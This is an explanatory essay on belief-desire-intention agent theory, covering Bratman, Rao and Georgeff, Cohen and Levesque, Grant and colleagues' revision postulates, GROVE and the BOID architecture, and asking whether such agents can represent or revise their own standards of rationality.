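# How belief-desire-intention agents can represent and revise their own standards of rationality

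## What is a belief-desire-intention agent, and where are its standards of rationality?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent works out what to do from three kinds of mental state. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the outcomes it would like, and its intentions are the aims and plans it has settled on. The model comes from 1980s philosophy of action, mainly the work of Michael Bratman at Stanford, and computer scientists soon turned it into a way of building software. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) reports that programmers had used it to manage telecommunications networks, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and model air combat.

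A standard of rationality is a condition that determines whether an agent's states, or its changes from one state to another, are rational. For example, an agent violates such a standard if it intends two things that it believes it cannot do together, even if nothing bad results. In most BDI programs, the standards are built into the code. The agent follows them because its designer made it that way, and it has no beliefs, desires or intentions about them.

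### Why intention is a state of its own

Many philosophers have tried to reduce intention to desire and belief. On their view, to intend to fly home on Sunday is just to have a suitable desire to fly home and suitable beliefs about how to do it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejected this, partly because desires and intentions have to meet different standards of rationality. He could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Intentions serve to coordinate what a person does over time, and a set of plans that cannot all succeed is no use for that.

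In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons to form intentions about the future rather than wait and decide on the day. First, people are not "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time and effort, and the moment of action is often a poor time to start. Second, people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. If Bratman has settled on a Sunday flight, his spouse can plan to meet it.

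Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of such plans, which are partial and leave much open at first. A partial plan still makes later decisions manageable because it rules out some options. For example, an agent deciding how to get from his hotel to the airport can't take the afternoon limousine, because he has already planned to see a friend then. He only has to choose between a cab and a bus, which he can weigh in the ordinary way, by speed and cost.

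Suppose a courier robot has a parcel for a clinic across town and intends to take the river road. It can then stop considering errands that would take it elsewhere and work out where to recharge on the way. Halfway there, it receives a traffic message that the hill road, closed since morning, has reopened and may be faster.

Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have dropped on a second look, because reconsidering takes time and effort. Suppose that the hill road would save the robot four minutes, but that comparing the routes properly (with a new battery estimate and a new slot at the clinic's gate) would take six. A robot that stopped to compare them would rightly switch roads, and it would arrive two minutes later than if it had never stopped. Bratman takes this to be at the heart of what makes an intention a commitment. He is replying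 to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what looks best given present beliefs. On that view, the robot has no reason to keep its intention once those beliefs turn out to be wrong, and it should think again.

Rao and Georgeff reach the same conclusion through engineering. Decision theory, as they describe it, requires a new choice whenever the environment changes, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end once started. Neither approach works in air traffic control, where the wind can shift while the system is still calculating a landing order. Constant recalculation uses up the time needed to act, and never reconsidering means carrying out plans that no longer make sense. Their solution is to have the system store the course of action it last chose, which is its intention, and reconsider it only sometimes.

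Some philosophers still hold that intentions are complexes of belief and desire. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that a designer has little need to settle the matter, since it is enough that intentions play a different role in the architecture from beliefs and desires. That seems right, and the same holds for standards of rationality. The demand that intentions fit together applies to whatever state commits the agent, even if that state turns out to consist of beliefs and desires.

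### One turn of the deliberation cycle

A BDI program runs in a loop called the deliberation cycle. Accounts of the loop differ in where they begin and how they divide it. Rao and Georgeff's version starts from a queue of events, while *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of recent work, starts from sensing. The courier example can follow the longer version.

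When the traffic message arrives, the robot replaces its belief that the hill road is closed with the belief that it is open. Agiollo and Omicini describe a belief revision function, which takes in new information together with the old beliefs and keeps the two from contradicting each other. The standard here is consistency of belief. The designer had to decide how the robot would meet it, for example by letting a newer message always override an older one, and the robot itself has no beliefs about consistency.

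Next the agent generates options. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) give their agent two sources of options. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the details of what the agent already intends; for the courier, it proposes two charging points along the river. An opportunity analyser responds to changes in the world, and it proposes the hill road. The standard for this step is means-end coherence, which requires a plan to be as detailed as the agent believes necessary by the time the detail is needed. The courier meets this standard because the designer made the means-end reasoner run before the battery gets low.

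An agent's stock of plans can also contain a standard, though a less visible one. Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems, the agent's plans are written in advance rather than computed as it runs. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system tested at Sydney airport, which had one agent for each arriving aircraft. These agents' plans contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Flying low at full speed might also have brought a plane in on time, but the aircraft agents never considered it because it wasn't in their plans. They therefore met a standard of fuel economy without weighing it against anything else.

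The courier then filters its options against its current intentions. Both charging points pass, but the hill road fails because the robot cannot drive on two roads at once. This is again a consistency requirement, now among intentions, and logicians have spelled out several versions of it, some stricter than others. The filter is only useful if it takes much less computation than full deliberation. Bratman and colleagues therefore allow for imperfect filters, including "leaky" ones that let some conflicting options through and "clogged" ones that block some harmless options. The designer, not the robot, decides how much leaking or clogging to accept.

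The robot then deliberates over the options that pass the filter and uses a rule to pick one charging point. Rao and Georgeff mention two possible rules. Maximising expected utility means choosing the option with the best average result, weighted by probability, while maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Suppose that one charging point is nearly always free but occasionally has a very long queue, while the other is slow every day. Expected utility may well favour the first, and maximin will favour the second. The robot follows whichever rule the programmer wrote, and it has no way to consider whether a parcel of medicine calls for more caution than a parcel of office paper.

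The robot then acts, turning off towards the charging point. This step has a standard too. An intention is supposed to control conduct when the time comes, so a robot that settled on a route and then stayed in the depot would fail as a planner. At the end of each pass, Rao and Georgeff's loop also drops goals and intentions that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve. The procedure for the second case, drop-impossible-attitudes, puts into code the philosophical standard that an agent should not go on intending what it believes to be impossible.

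An option that conflicts with an intention, as the hill road does, can still trigger reconsideration. In the design of Bratman and colleagues, a filter override runs alongside the filter and lets a conflicting option through if it meets a preset condition. Suppose the courier's condition is an estimated saving of at least ten minutes. The traffic message gives a smaller figure, so the robot drives on. Had the figure been fifteen, the robot would have deliberated again about taking the river road, and might still have kept that intention. The threshold has to be high enough that the robot doesn't dither at every junction but low enough that it doesn't miss good roads. Bratman and colleagues say that striking this balance is one of the robot designer's jobs, and other researchers have since compared many such reconsideration policies in simulation.

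The sequencing agent in OASIS kept to a landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or that the next one could not meet its landing time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider. Rao and Georgeff do not claim that this degree of commitment is right for every agent, and they leave the choice to the user, who can fit it to the application. The user may not be the same person who makes the choice in the repair-robot and courier cases, but is still outside the agent.

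### Conforming, representing, revising

During that pass through the cycle, the courier only conforms to its standards. To conform, an agent needs only to have states, and changes of state, that meet the standard's condition. It represents a standard when the standard is the content of one of its states, such as a belief that it should reopen a route only to save ten minutes or more. It revises a standard when it uses its own reasoning to change the standard it goes by.

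People also often conform to standards without representing them. Bratman points out that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They would get hopelessly tangled if they did so regularly, so they rely on habits of stopping to think after some kinds of news but not others. On his account, not reconsidering is reasonable when it comes from a habit that is expected to have a good enough long-run effect on the satisfaction of the person's rational desires. The person doesn't need to have ever put the habit into words.

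Calling reconsideration metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, as some researchers do, can overstate what a program does. Cariani separates a deflationary sense of the word, which covers any monitoring or control of one's thinking, from an inflationary sense, which requires a module dedicated to that task. He considers a program that decides whether to deliberate by comparing two rough quantities, one of them its distance from its current target. He doubts that it does any metareasoning in the inflationary sense, since it could equally be described as responding to salient features of its surroundings. The courier's override is similar. It compares a number in a traffic message with the number ten. The comparison controls the robot's thinking, but it is a comparison of journey times, and the robot has no representation of when thinking is worthwhile.

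Suppose the designer gives the courier robot a belief about its own rule, that it reopens a route only for a saving of at least ten minutes. When the dispatcher asks why it ignored the hill road, the robot can now give the rule. It can also predict that it will ignore a nine-minute saving tomorrow. It might keep a tally, find that the rule has lost it forty minutes this week, and come to believe that a threshold of eight would work better. But the threshold would stay at ten, because nothing in the program allows a belief to change it. The robot can represent its standard but cannot revise it. Its belief only describes the threshold, and would become false if an engineer changed the threshold without updating the belief.

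An agent whose standards are changed by an engineer has not revised them itself, though the two cases look alike from the outside. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) describe a household robot called Bobby, which at first drops each task as soon as somebody gives it another. The owner complains, and the manufacturer updates the software. The new Bobby keeps its commitments but puts everything off until the last minute, and arrives at the grocery store just after closing time. After another update, Bobby schedules its tasks sensibly but cannot reschedule them, so when it is told at midday to clean the house, neither the shopping nor the dinner gets done. Both changes to how Bobby keeps its commitments come from software updates rather than from Bobby itself.

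For the courier to revise its own threshold, its judgement about the threshold has to be able to change it. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one might ultimately want an agent that can alter its own override, raising the thresholds when it realises that it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it notices too many missed opportunities. The words "realises" and "notices" matter, because a simple counter could also raise the threshold after each wasted stop without the robot forming any judgement about it. If instead the robot concludes from its tally that ten is too high, and sets the override to eight for that reason, it has revised a standard that it represents. It still relies on a further standard, that thinking should be worth the time it takes, which the designer has built in as firmly as before.

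Bratman's discussion gives some reason to think that representing a standard can cause problems even if the agent cannot revise it. He takes up J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that acts are right if they follow rules with good consequences. Smart asked why someone who accepts a rule only for its good consequences should keep to it when breaking it would plainly do more good, and he called such loyalty "rule-worship". The same objection can be raised against habits of reconsideration. Bratman answers that when it is obvious to a reflective agent that reconsidering would be worth the effort, the agent must reconsider, unless it has some special reason to distrust its own judgement. He conjectures that the designer of an artificial planner can ignore the problem. The designer picks whichever strategy does well enough in the long run and builds it into the architecture.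 Because the designer justifies the strategy and the machine only acts on it, neither has to follow the strategy while recognising that its own reasons for accepting it favour an exception.

The conjecture suits the courier as first described. Suppose the dispatcher sends it a complete plan for the hill road, which would take one minute to adopt and save eight. The override blocks the plan and the robot loses seven minutes, but the designer can accept the loss because a threshold of ten gives good results across a year of deliveries. If the robot also has a belief about the threshold, and another that the threshold is there to save time, it can work out that following the rule today defeats the rule's purpose. It is then in the position of Bratman's reflective agent, but it still has no way to act on that conclusion.

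## Which conditions make a belief-desire-intention agent rational?

The courier's designer wrote its standards into its code. Logicians have written such standards as formulas so they can prove what any agent that meets them will do. Some formulas concern how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions fit together at one moment. Others concern how long an intention lasts and what else has to change when a belief changes.

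### How beliefs, goals and intentions fit together

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes an agent's mind in terms of possible worlds. A courier robot that doesn't know whether the bridge on the river road is open regards two worlds as possible, one with the bridge open and one with it closed. Each world is a tree, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the robot has a choice of actions. The robot believes whatever is true in all the worlds it regards as possible. It also has a set of goal worlds and a set of intention worlds. Its goals are whatever is true in all the goal worlds, and its intentions are whatever is true in all the intention worlds. Goals here are desires that the agent has chosen to pursue, and unlike desires in general, they must be consistent with one another.

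An outcome is optional if at least one branch leads to it, and inevitable if every branch does. Rao and Georgeff's main condition is strong realism. Every world that the agent regards as possible must contain a goal world, which is the same tree, usually with some branches cut away. Every goal world must contain an intention world in the same way. Two formulas follow, for any statement α that makes no claim that something is inevitable:

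GOAL(α) → BEL(α)

INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)

For example, if the courier has the goal that some branch leads to the clinic, it believes that some branch does. It doesn't have to believe that it will get there.

According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) used a different condition, called realism, which requires every goal world to be one the agent regards as possible. This gives the reverse formula, BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ), so an agent that believes the sun will rise tomorrow also has the sunrise as a goal. Rao and Georgeff consider this overcommitment, and strong realism avoids it.

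Strong realism is demanding in its own way, though. Suppose the clinic is on an island and the courier isn't sure the ferry is running. In one of the worlds it regards as possible, no branch ends with the parcel delivered, so it doesn't believe that delivery is optional. By the two formulas, it can then neither have delivery as a goal nor intend it. A person in that position would probably still try to deliver the parcel.

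van Zee and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they take from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham: an agent that intends an action cannot believe that the action's preconditions fail. Their household robot Bobby can plan a dinner on the assumption that the guests will come, and has to drop the plan only if it learns that they won't. The courier could likewise head for the ferry. But this condition lets in some strange plans. Bobby has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, and intends to buy the food now and the equipment two steps later. If Bobby could rob a bank in between, the two intentions are coherent. If nothing else would make them so, it may follow from Bobby's beliefs and intentions that it will rob the bank, however much it would like to avoid that. Van Zee and colleagues raise the case themselves.

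Rao and Georgeff also require an agent to believe that it has each of its goals and intentions. If it intends a single basic action now, it must attempt that action, though it may not succeed. It must also give up every intention eventually, which stops it from putting things off forever.

### How long an intention should last

Cohen and Levesque build persistence into the definition of intention. Their central notion is a persistent goal, which can be written as follows, with the agent's name left out:

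P-GOAL(φ) ≡ GOAL(later φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(always ¬φ), ¬GOAL(later φ))

An agent has a persistent goal φ when it has the goal that φ come true later, believes that φ is not true yet, and will not give up the goal before it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be. An agent intends an action when it has the persistent goal of having done the action just after believing that it was about to do it.

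This defines intention out of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff take intention as basic instead and put persistence into separate axioms, so that different agents can have different amounts of it. They give three commitment strategies. Each applies to an agent that intends φ to come true eventually on every branch, and each fixes how long the agent keeps that intention:

- Blind commitment: INTEND(inevitable eventually φ) until BEL(φ).
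- Single-minded commitment: INTEND(inevitable eventually φ) until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional eventually φ).
- Open-minded commitment: INTEND(inevitable eventually φ) until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional eventually φ).

If the only road to the clinic washes away, a blindly committed courier still intends to deliver the parcel, while a single-minded courier drops that intention once it believes delivery is impossible. If the clinic cancels the order while the road is still open, the single-minded courier drives on because delivery is still possible, but an open-minded courier turns back because delivery is no longer its goal. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it can change its goals but won't reconsider a method once it has committed to one.

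A blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded, because every intention ends at some point and a blind one ends only when the agent believes this. On the washed-out road, the blind courier would end up wrongly convinced that it had delivered the parcel. If the agent's beliefs are always true, the same reasoning shows that it really does succeed. Rao and Georgeff criticize this result because the proof never uses the axiom that connects intending with acting, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then prove a more useful result about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and doesn't lose its beliefs along the way.

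The computer scientist Munindar Singh made a similar complaint about Cohen and Levesque's theory, along with two others. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) revises the theory to answer him. In the original theory, a persistent goal comes true even if the agent does nothing to achieve it, as long as the agent never wrongly believes that the goal has come true and doesn't decide that it is impossible before dropping it. The revised theory adds an assumption against endless procrastination: unless the agent comes to think the goal impossible, at some point it has a course of action that it believes it is carrying out and that will bring the goal about.

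Singh also noticed that Cohen and Levesque's agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only for something it believes is not yet true, and an agent that has just rung an alarm believes that it has just rung one. Creel and colleagues reply that an agent intends an action for some outcome, and the outcomes differ. The second ring warns the people within earshot now, and a lumberjack's second chop is meant to cut deeper than the first. This seems right, and it improves the theory, since people rarely intend an action without a result in mind.

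Singh's remaining complaint is that the original definition requires an agent to know in advance every step that leads to what it intends, so it cannot pursue two aims unless it already knows how their steps will interleave. Creel and colleagues distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which also includes a plan that the agent believes it is now carrying out. The courier can weakly intend to deliver a parcel and to post a letter without having worked out the order. Weak intentions therefore let the logic represent partial plans, which were Bratman's starting point.

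### The pain of a filling

A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. A logic of intention should be able to distinguish what an agent intends from what she only expects, and realism makes this hard. If all the patient's goal worlds are among the worlds she regards as possible, and every filling in those worlds hurts, then she feels pain in all her goal worlds, and the pain is therefore a goal.

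Cohen and Levesque argue that a dental patient who expects pain doesn't intend it, because an intention requires a persistent goal and her goal of being in pain need not persist. She would drop it if she stopped believing that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that this only works if she does stop believing it at some point. If she remains sure for the rest of her life, Cohen and Levesque's theory still implies that she intends the pain.

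In their own logic, an agent can have extra goal worlds that correspond to none of the worlds it regards as possible. If the patient has a goal world in which the filling is painless, pain isn't true in all her goal worlds, so it isn't a goal. The following three statements can then be true together, where φ is the filling and γ the pain:

GOAL(φ) ∧ BEL(inevitable always (φ → γ)) ∧ ¬GOAL(γ)

She can still use her belief about the pain, for example to decide to bring a painkiller. The solution works but is somewhat artificial, because it requires her to have a goal world that she considers impossible.

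In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends every logical truth and everything that follows from its other intentions. A patient who intends to have a filling therefore intends to have a filling or a haircut. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this general problem, known as logical omniscience, and say that a weaker kind of semantics would partly relieve it. Creel and colleagues concede that their revised theory still has all of this problem and some of the side-effect problem.

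### When intentions also have to be the best available

None of the conditions so far compares one set of intentions with another. A courier could meet all of them while taking the slowest road in the city. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, add values and costs, so that they can require an agent's intentions to be the best available. They describe the agent's mind as a structure with five parts:

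S = ⟨B, D, I, v, (c, C)⟩

B is the set of beliefs, together with everything that follows from them. D is the set of desires, and the function v gives a value to each set of desires. C contains the actions whose cost the agent knows, and the function c gives a cost to each set of those actions. I is the set of intentions. An intention is a pair ⟨α, θ⟩, meaning that the agent will do α to bring about θ, and the agent picks its intentions from a stock of such pairs, called recipes. The structure is rational if it meets five axioms:

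- A1: B is consistent.
- A2: for every ⟨α, θ⟩ in I, the agent believes that it can do α now and that doing α will bring about θ.
- A3: the goals θ in I are consistent with one another.
- A4: B does not entail any goal θ in I, so the agent isn't trying to achieve what it believes to be true already.
- A5: no other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a higher benefit, where ben(I) = v(goals(I)) − c(actions(I)).

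A structure that meets A1 to A4 is weakly rational. Grant and colleagues illustrate the difference between weak rationality and rationality with a man in Paris who wants to visit a colleague in London. If he takes a taxi to the airport, has a good lunch there and flies, he satisfies desires worth 1,100 at a cost of 590, for a benefit of 510. If he takes the bus, eats takeaway food and flies, he satisfies desires worth 1,035 at a cost of 540, for a benefit of 495. The bus plan can be weakly rational, but only the taxi plan is rational, because its benefit is higher.

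The first four axioms don't enforce the basic rule against intending two things that an agent knows it can't do together. The traveller cannot take both the taxi and the bus, and Grant and colleagues represent this by giving the pair an infinite cost. But costs only enter at A5, so a traveller who intends to take both is still weakly rational.

A4 also causes a problem for conditional goals. The goal attached to the flight is "if at the airport, then in London", and the traveller believes that he isn't at the airport. In classical logic, which Grant and colleagues use, that belief entails the conditional. A4 therefore forbids the flight in the example if it is read strictly. A stronger kind of conditional would fix this.

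Grant and colleagues then give postulates for each kind of change. When an agent gives up a belief f, for example:

- The new structure S′ is rational.
- B′ is B with f removed, by a standard method of belief revision.
- D, v, c and C stay the same.
- I′ is as close as possible to I: of the sets that would make the structure rational, the agent chooses one that shares the most intentions with I and, if several are equal in that respect, the smallest of those.

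The same pattern applies when an agent gains a belief. An agent that gains a desire also needs a value for every set of desires that includes the new one. The closeness requirement is called parsimony, and Grant and colleagues defend it by arguing that small changes take less effort and make the agent easier for others to predict.

The postulates also cover orders from an owner to adopt an intention, and they depend on the kind of order. The agent may be told to adopt the intention only if it can do so without losing any benefit. Without that condition, the agent has to make the intention rational by changing something else, such as by changing a belief, setting the action's cost to zero or adding a desire. For example, when the traveller's boss tells him to take a taxi, the taxi's cost drops to zero, as if the company were paying.

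### The courier loses its road

Suppose the courier intends to drive the river road and deliver a parcel to the clinic, to book a slot at the clinic's gate, and to post a letter near the depot. The hill road is closed, so the river road is the only way to the clinic. Delivery is worth 100. A slot saves waiting, which adds 15 if the parcel arrives and nothing otherwise. Posting the letter is worth 12. The drive subtracts 30, the booking 5 and the letter 4. The total benefit is 127 − 39 = 88, and no other selection of these three intentions has a higher total.

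Now the river floods, and the courier gives up its belief that driving the river road will get the parcel delivered. Any set of intentions that includes the drive fails A2, which leaves four possibilities:

| Remaining intentions | Value | Cost | Benefit | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Book the slot and post the letter | 12 | 9 | 3 | Weakly rational |
| Book the slot | 0 | 5 | −5 | Weakly rational |
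| Post the letter | 12 | 4 | 8 | Rational |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Weakly rational |

The courier keeps the letter. It drops the booking because the booking now costs 5 and brings in nothing. Its mind doesn't record that the booking was for the delivery. A1 to A4 alone would have let the courier still book a slot at a clinic that it couldn't reach. Grant and colleagues' traveller drops his taxi for the same reason. When bad weather stops the flight, the taxi and the airport lunch would cost 90 and bring in only 70, so he eats at home or gets a takeaway.

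This way of removing dependent intentions can fail. Suppose booking a slot is free. Booking the slot and posting the letter then has a benefit of 8, the same as posting the letter alone. Parsimony favours the pair, because it shares two intentions with the old set rather than one. The courier therefore still intends to book a useless slot because it intended to before. An agent that stored the reason for each intention would avoid this. Cohen and Levesque's agents can do something similar by adopting an intention relative to other intentions or beliefs. Van Zee and colleagues also treat some intentions as assumptions on which others depend, so an agent that drops one may have to drop more.

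A5 also conflicts with Bratman's point about stability. A courier that satisfies A5 has to switch to the faster hill road even when comparing the routes takes more time than the switch saves, because c includes the cost of acting but not the cost of thinking. The courier can't stay on the river road on grounds of parsimony, which only applies to choices between sets with equal benefit. Grant and colleagues place their model somewhere between intentions that an agent rarely reconsiders and the constant optimising of decision theory, but on this point it is much closer to the optimising.

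The thinking could also take a lot of computation. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether a weakly rational structure is also rational is co-NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the structure grows. The agent also can't safely consider only sets of intentions close to its present one, because they show that with just two actions and two desires, different changes of belief can lead to every possible set of intentions, including the empty set.

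### GROVE and the order of steps

A BDI program often works on several multi-step plans at once. In the doctoral thesis *GROVE*, Leask argues that most formal theories of intention revision are hard to apply to such programs, while researchers who study the programs have paid little attention to whether the revised intentions are the best available. GROVE is a model of a BDI agent that is meant to address both problems.

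GROVE starts from the agent's goals and the plans for achieving them. These form trees because a plan can contain goals that need their own plans. Each way through a tree gives a sequence of steps. GROVE combines the sequences for different goals into interleavings, which are complete orderings of the steps for everything the agent intends to do. It discards those the agent couldn't execute and ranks the rest by preference, and the agent commits to the most preferred one.

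Grant and colleagues had already required intentions to be optimal as well as consistent. GROVE extends both requirements to whole courses of action. Suppose the post office closes at five. A courier that drives to the clinic first will get back too late to post the letter, while one that posts the letter first can do both. Grant and colleagues leave time out of their model, so their five axioms treat the two orders alike. GROVE would discard the order that fails. It would also discard an interleaving in which the traveller takes both the taxi and the bus, without needing an infinite cost to rule it out.

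Leask's example is a rover collecting rocks on Mars. It decides to fetch a promising rock, but gives up when the rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder. Later the rover's wheels slip, and one of its samples falls into the collection bin by accident. The rover should drop its intention to put that sample in the bin, as A4 requires, because the sample is already there. Another sample has fallen on the ground, and the rover should pick it up and deposit it if it can. When the rover can't collect everything, it may have to give up a rock that it has already made progress towards, if an incompatible aim is preferable overall.

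Leask shows that GROVE is weakly rational in Grant and colleagues' sense, meaning that it satisfies A1 to A4. Weak rationality leaves out A5, which measures the best course of action by value minus cost. A GROVE agent still looks for the best course of action, but it measures "best" by a preference over interleavings.

Considering every possible interleaving may take too much computation, so Leask also gives a bounded version that examines only a sample, and works out conditions under which it still commits to a rational interleaving. This partly addresses Bratman's concern with limited resources, but it limits how many futures the agent examines, whereas Bratman asked when the agent should pause to examine any.

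### Could the agent state these conditions itself?

Grant and colleagues state A5 by comparing the benefit of I with the benefit of every alternative. Their agent could not state A5, because its beliefs are only about its surroundings and which recipes it can carry out, and its language has no words for its own intentions, values or benefits. The courier with the useless booking therefore cannot believe that its intentions are worse than they could be. Similarly, the requirement to commit to the most preferred interleaving is part of Leask's description of how a GROVE agent runs.

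An owner's orders can change what an agent values, but they don't change the standard that makes its intentions rational. When the traveller's boss tells him to call a customer, he gains a desire for a meeting. That desire is worth 1,100, as much as all his other desires together, and the call becomes rational. Grant and colleagues describe such an agent as changing its fundamental values, but it still has to choose the set of intentions with the highest benefit, and it has no view about that requirement.

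Rao and Georgeff's agent is a harder case because it believes the conditions of its own rationality. Those conditions are axioms of a logic whose language can describe the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and by a rule called necessitation, the agent believes every formula that is valid in the logic. A single-minded courier, for example, believes that it will keep its intention to deliver the parcel until it believes it has delivered the parcel or no longer believes it can. Rao and Georgeff argue that their agent can therefore work out that it will reach its goal if it sticks to its intentions, and may fail if it doesn't. So it won't drop an intention merely because it expects the intention to succeed, a mistake known as the "Little Nell" problem.

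The agent represents its standards in a sense, but not in a way that would let it question them. The axioms hold in every world of the model, including every world that the agent regards as possible, so it believes them in the same way it believes that the parcel either will or won't arrive. A single-minded courier therefore can't conceive of being open-minded, let alone ask whether that would be better.

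The agent also lacks a single belief that covers its whole strategy. It has separate beliefs about delivering the parcel, posting the letter, and so on, because the logic cannot express statements about all propositions at once. Creel and colleagues ran into the same limit in Cohen and Levesque's language when they tried to define an intention as aiming at some outcome or other. They solved this by adding objects to the model that stand for outcomes, so that the language could refer to them.

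An agent that could state its own standards would need something similar to express a thought such as "I keep every intention until I believe that it is achieved or impossible". The theorist would also have to stop treating that thought as an axiom, so that the agent could regard it as false, or as true but unwise. And the agent's verdict would have to affect what it does next. Rao and Georgeff's agent can have intentions about its own intentions, but it acts only on intentions to perform actions, so if the single-minded courier came to intend to be open-minded, its behaviour would not change.

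## Which mental states have been added to beliefs, desires and intentions, and do they carry standards?

Perhaps the single-minded courier needs another kind of mental state before it can question its own strategy. Researchers have added obligations, norms and values to beliefs, desires and intentions, though mostly to help agents coexist with other agents rather than examine their own reasoning. But an obligation can concern thinking as well as driving, just as a judge ought to hear both sides before making up her mind. It therefore matters whether each new state is about what the agent does in the world or how it should reason.

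### Why three states seemed too few

Suppose the city bans delivery robots from the streets around a school in the early afternoon. The courier has to represent the ban to be able to break it when insulin must reach the clinic in time, or to explain why it took the long way round. If its designer just left those streets out of the robot's plans, it would never break the ban, but it couldn't do either of these things.

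In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) consider the objection that a program doesn't need explicit norms because its code already describes ideal behaviour. They answer, following the computer scientist Frank Dignum, that autonomous agents can violate their obligations. An agent may do so because a desire is stronger than the obligation or because two obligations conflict. The agent they have in mind faces more demands than it can meet, so its main problem is deciding which to follow rather than working out how.

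Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, object instead that most formal theories don't distinguish desires from goals. Desires, unlike goals, can conflict, and they don't always combine. Someone may want to spend time with his family and want to finish a paper without wanting to do both at once. A theory that has only goals can't explain how an agent gets from such desires to a workable set of goals, and this omission matters more when some of the agent's motives come from other people.

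They also separate obligations from norms. An obligation usually results from something the agent has done, such as ordering a book, and the agent owes it to somebody in particular. A norm belongs to a group, applies to its members, and tends to last longer.

### BOID: four sets of rules and an order among them

BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a component of the agent, and in the version that Broersen and colleagues implemented, each component is a set of rules of the form φ ↪ w. An obligation rule might be "if I go to the conference, I don't spend too much money". The agent starts from its observations W, which nothing can override, and builds up a set of conclusions called an extension:

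E₀ = W

Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ ∪ {w})

Th stands for everything that follows logically. A rule φ ↪ w applies if the extension contains φ and does not contain ¬w. A function ρ gives every rule a number, and at each step the agent uses the lowest-numbered rule that applies and would add something new. When no such rule is left, the agent passes the extension to a planner, which works out what to do.

Feedback loops connect the components, so each time the agent uses an obligation, intention or desire rule, it returns to its belief rules to work out what follows before going further. For instance, a desire to go to the dentist can lead to the belief that there will be pain, but not to a desire for the pain. BOID handles this side-effect problem, which Cohen and Levesque struggled with, by keeping belief rules and desire rules separate.

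The numbers also order the components, since every rule in one component has a lower number than every rule in the next. Of the 24 possible orders of the four components, Broersen and colleagues keep the six that start with beliefs, and they call agents with these orders realistic. They illustrate why with somebody who wants a long holiday but believes that he can't get time off and therefore won't have the holiday. If beliefs come first, he concludes that he won't have it, but if desires come first, he concludes that he will have it even though he can't get time off, which is wishful thinking.

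The six realistic orders differ in two respects:

| Order | Place of intentions | Desires or obligations first? |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Before both (simple-minded) | Obligations (social) |
| BIDO | Before both (simple-minded) | Desires (selfish) |
| BOID | Between the two | Obligations (social) |
| BDIO | Between the two | Desires (selfish) |
| BODI | After both (open-minded) | Obligations (social) |
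| BDOI | After both (open-minded) | Desires (selfish) |

Their fullest example concerns a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go, is obliged not to spend too much if it goes, and wants a better hotel. It also believes that a secretary has already booked an expensive ticket, so that it can only stay within its budget by taking a cheap hotel. The social order BIOD and the selfish order BIDO lead to different hotels:

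| Step | BIOD | BIDO |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The ticket is expensive | The ticket is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Third component | Obligation: don't spend too much | Desire: take the better hotel |
| Back to beliefs | So the hotel must be cheap | So the trip costs too much |
| Fourth component | The desire no longer applies | The obligation no longer applies |
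| Result | Cheap hotel, within budget | Better hotel, over budget |

Broersen and colleagues report the same two hotels, but their printed rules don't quite produce them. The rules swap the cheap hotel and the better one, and they leave out the belief that an expensive ticket and a better hotel together cost too much. Without that belief, the selfish agent's obligation would still apply, and the agent would conclude that it had taken the better hotel and kept to its budget.

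A designer can also leave part of the order open, for example by putting desires right after beliefs but not ranking obligations against intentions. The agent then builds several extensions, and an extra component selects one. The agent has to complete each extension before choosing, as an example from earlier work by Dignum and others shows. Al has promised one job to Bob and another to Chris, and he can't do both. If he decides against Bob's job, he ought to tell Bob. Even if the job is trivial, Al will look unreliable if he says nothing, and he would miss this if he compared only the two jobs. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select an extension, such as picking one at random or taking the one with the most desires. They find drawbacks in each and leave the question to further research.

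### The priority order as a standard

In BOID, the priority order ρ is the standard of rationality, because it determines which conclusion is right for an agent. The two agents at the conference have the same beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, but they book different hotels because their priority orders differ, and neither makes a mistake by its own order.

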